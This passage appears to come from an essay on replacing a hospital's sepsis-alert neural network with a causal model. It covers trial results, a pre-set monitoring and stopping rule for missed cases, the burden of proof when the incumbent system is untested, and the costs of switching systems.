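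Suppose 12.0 per cent of patients die on wards using the network and 11.6 per cent on wards using the causal model. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.1 points lower to 0.3 points higher with the causal model. The causal model meets the standard for non-inferiority, but the trial has not shown that it saves lives.

The hospital then introduces the causal model on a few wards like those in the trial. It excludes transplant recipients and other groups with few patients in the data. The network keeps running in the background so that staff can switch back to it quickly.

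Monitoring needs a stopping rule that the hospital sets in advance. Staff review every confirmed sepsis case, about 50 a month on these wards, and record whether the model caught it early. They track cases rather than alerts because prompt treatment can make a correct alert look false. The model missed 38 per cent of cases in the silent run, and the rule is meant to detect a rise to 50 per cent. Each missed case adds ln(0.50/0.38), or 0.27, to a running score, and each caught case subtracts 0.22. The score never falls below zero. If it reaches 4, the hospital switches back to the network.

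Under this rule, a model that still misses 38 per cent of cases would trigger a false alarm about once every 2,000 patients, or less than once every three years. If the miss rate rose to 50 per cent, the alarm would take about 110 patients to trigger, and the model would by then have missed about 13 more cases than expected. A lower threshold would trigger the alarm sooner but cause more needless switches. Some events should stop the model immediately, such as a loss of laboratory data that the model failed to report.

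### Who has to prove what

The hospital in the example can test both systems. In practice, the system in use may never have been properly tested, and people disagree about who then bears the burden of proof.

One view is that the burden of proof should still fall on those proposing the new system. Staff know when the old system is unreliable, such as which alerts to doubt after surgery. Years of use would probably have exposed any frequent and obvious fault, even if nobody kept good records. A new system might have faults that nobody has had a chance to notice. Nastl and Hardt also place the burden on supporters of causal techniques, though they were discussing research claims rather than purchases.

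The opposite answer is that being installed first is no evidence of safety. Favouring the existing system lets a weak product set the standard for its successors. The substantial-equivalence route for American medical devices carries this risk, because showing that a new device is equivalent to one that nobody tested on patients does not replace the missing tests. Long use may also reveal little about rare or hidden failures. When a network misses a case of sepsis and the patient dies, the death can look like any other death from sepsis.

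The second answer is stronger where a fair test is easy and safe, as it is for a silent sepsis model. The hospital should test both systems and consider having no alerts, since an untested system may be worse than none. The first answer is stronger where a test would take decades or endanger people, as it might when replacing an aircraft system that already has millions of safe flight hours.

Switching also has risks that a comparison of the two models leaves out. Engineers may connect a data feed incorrectly, staff may misread a new score, and other software may depend on the old score. Suppose the hospital expects such problems to cause six deaths during the change, after which the new model will prevent three deaths a year. If the hospital replaces the new model less than two years later, the switch will have caused more deaths than it prevented. Retraining the existing network would avoid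 many of these problems, because the screens, connections and routines would stay the same.
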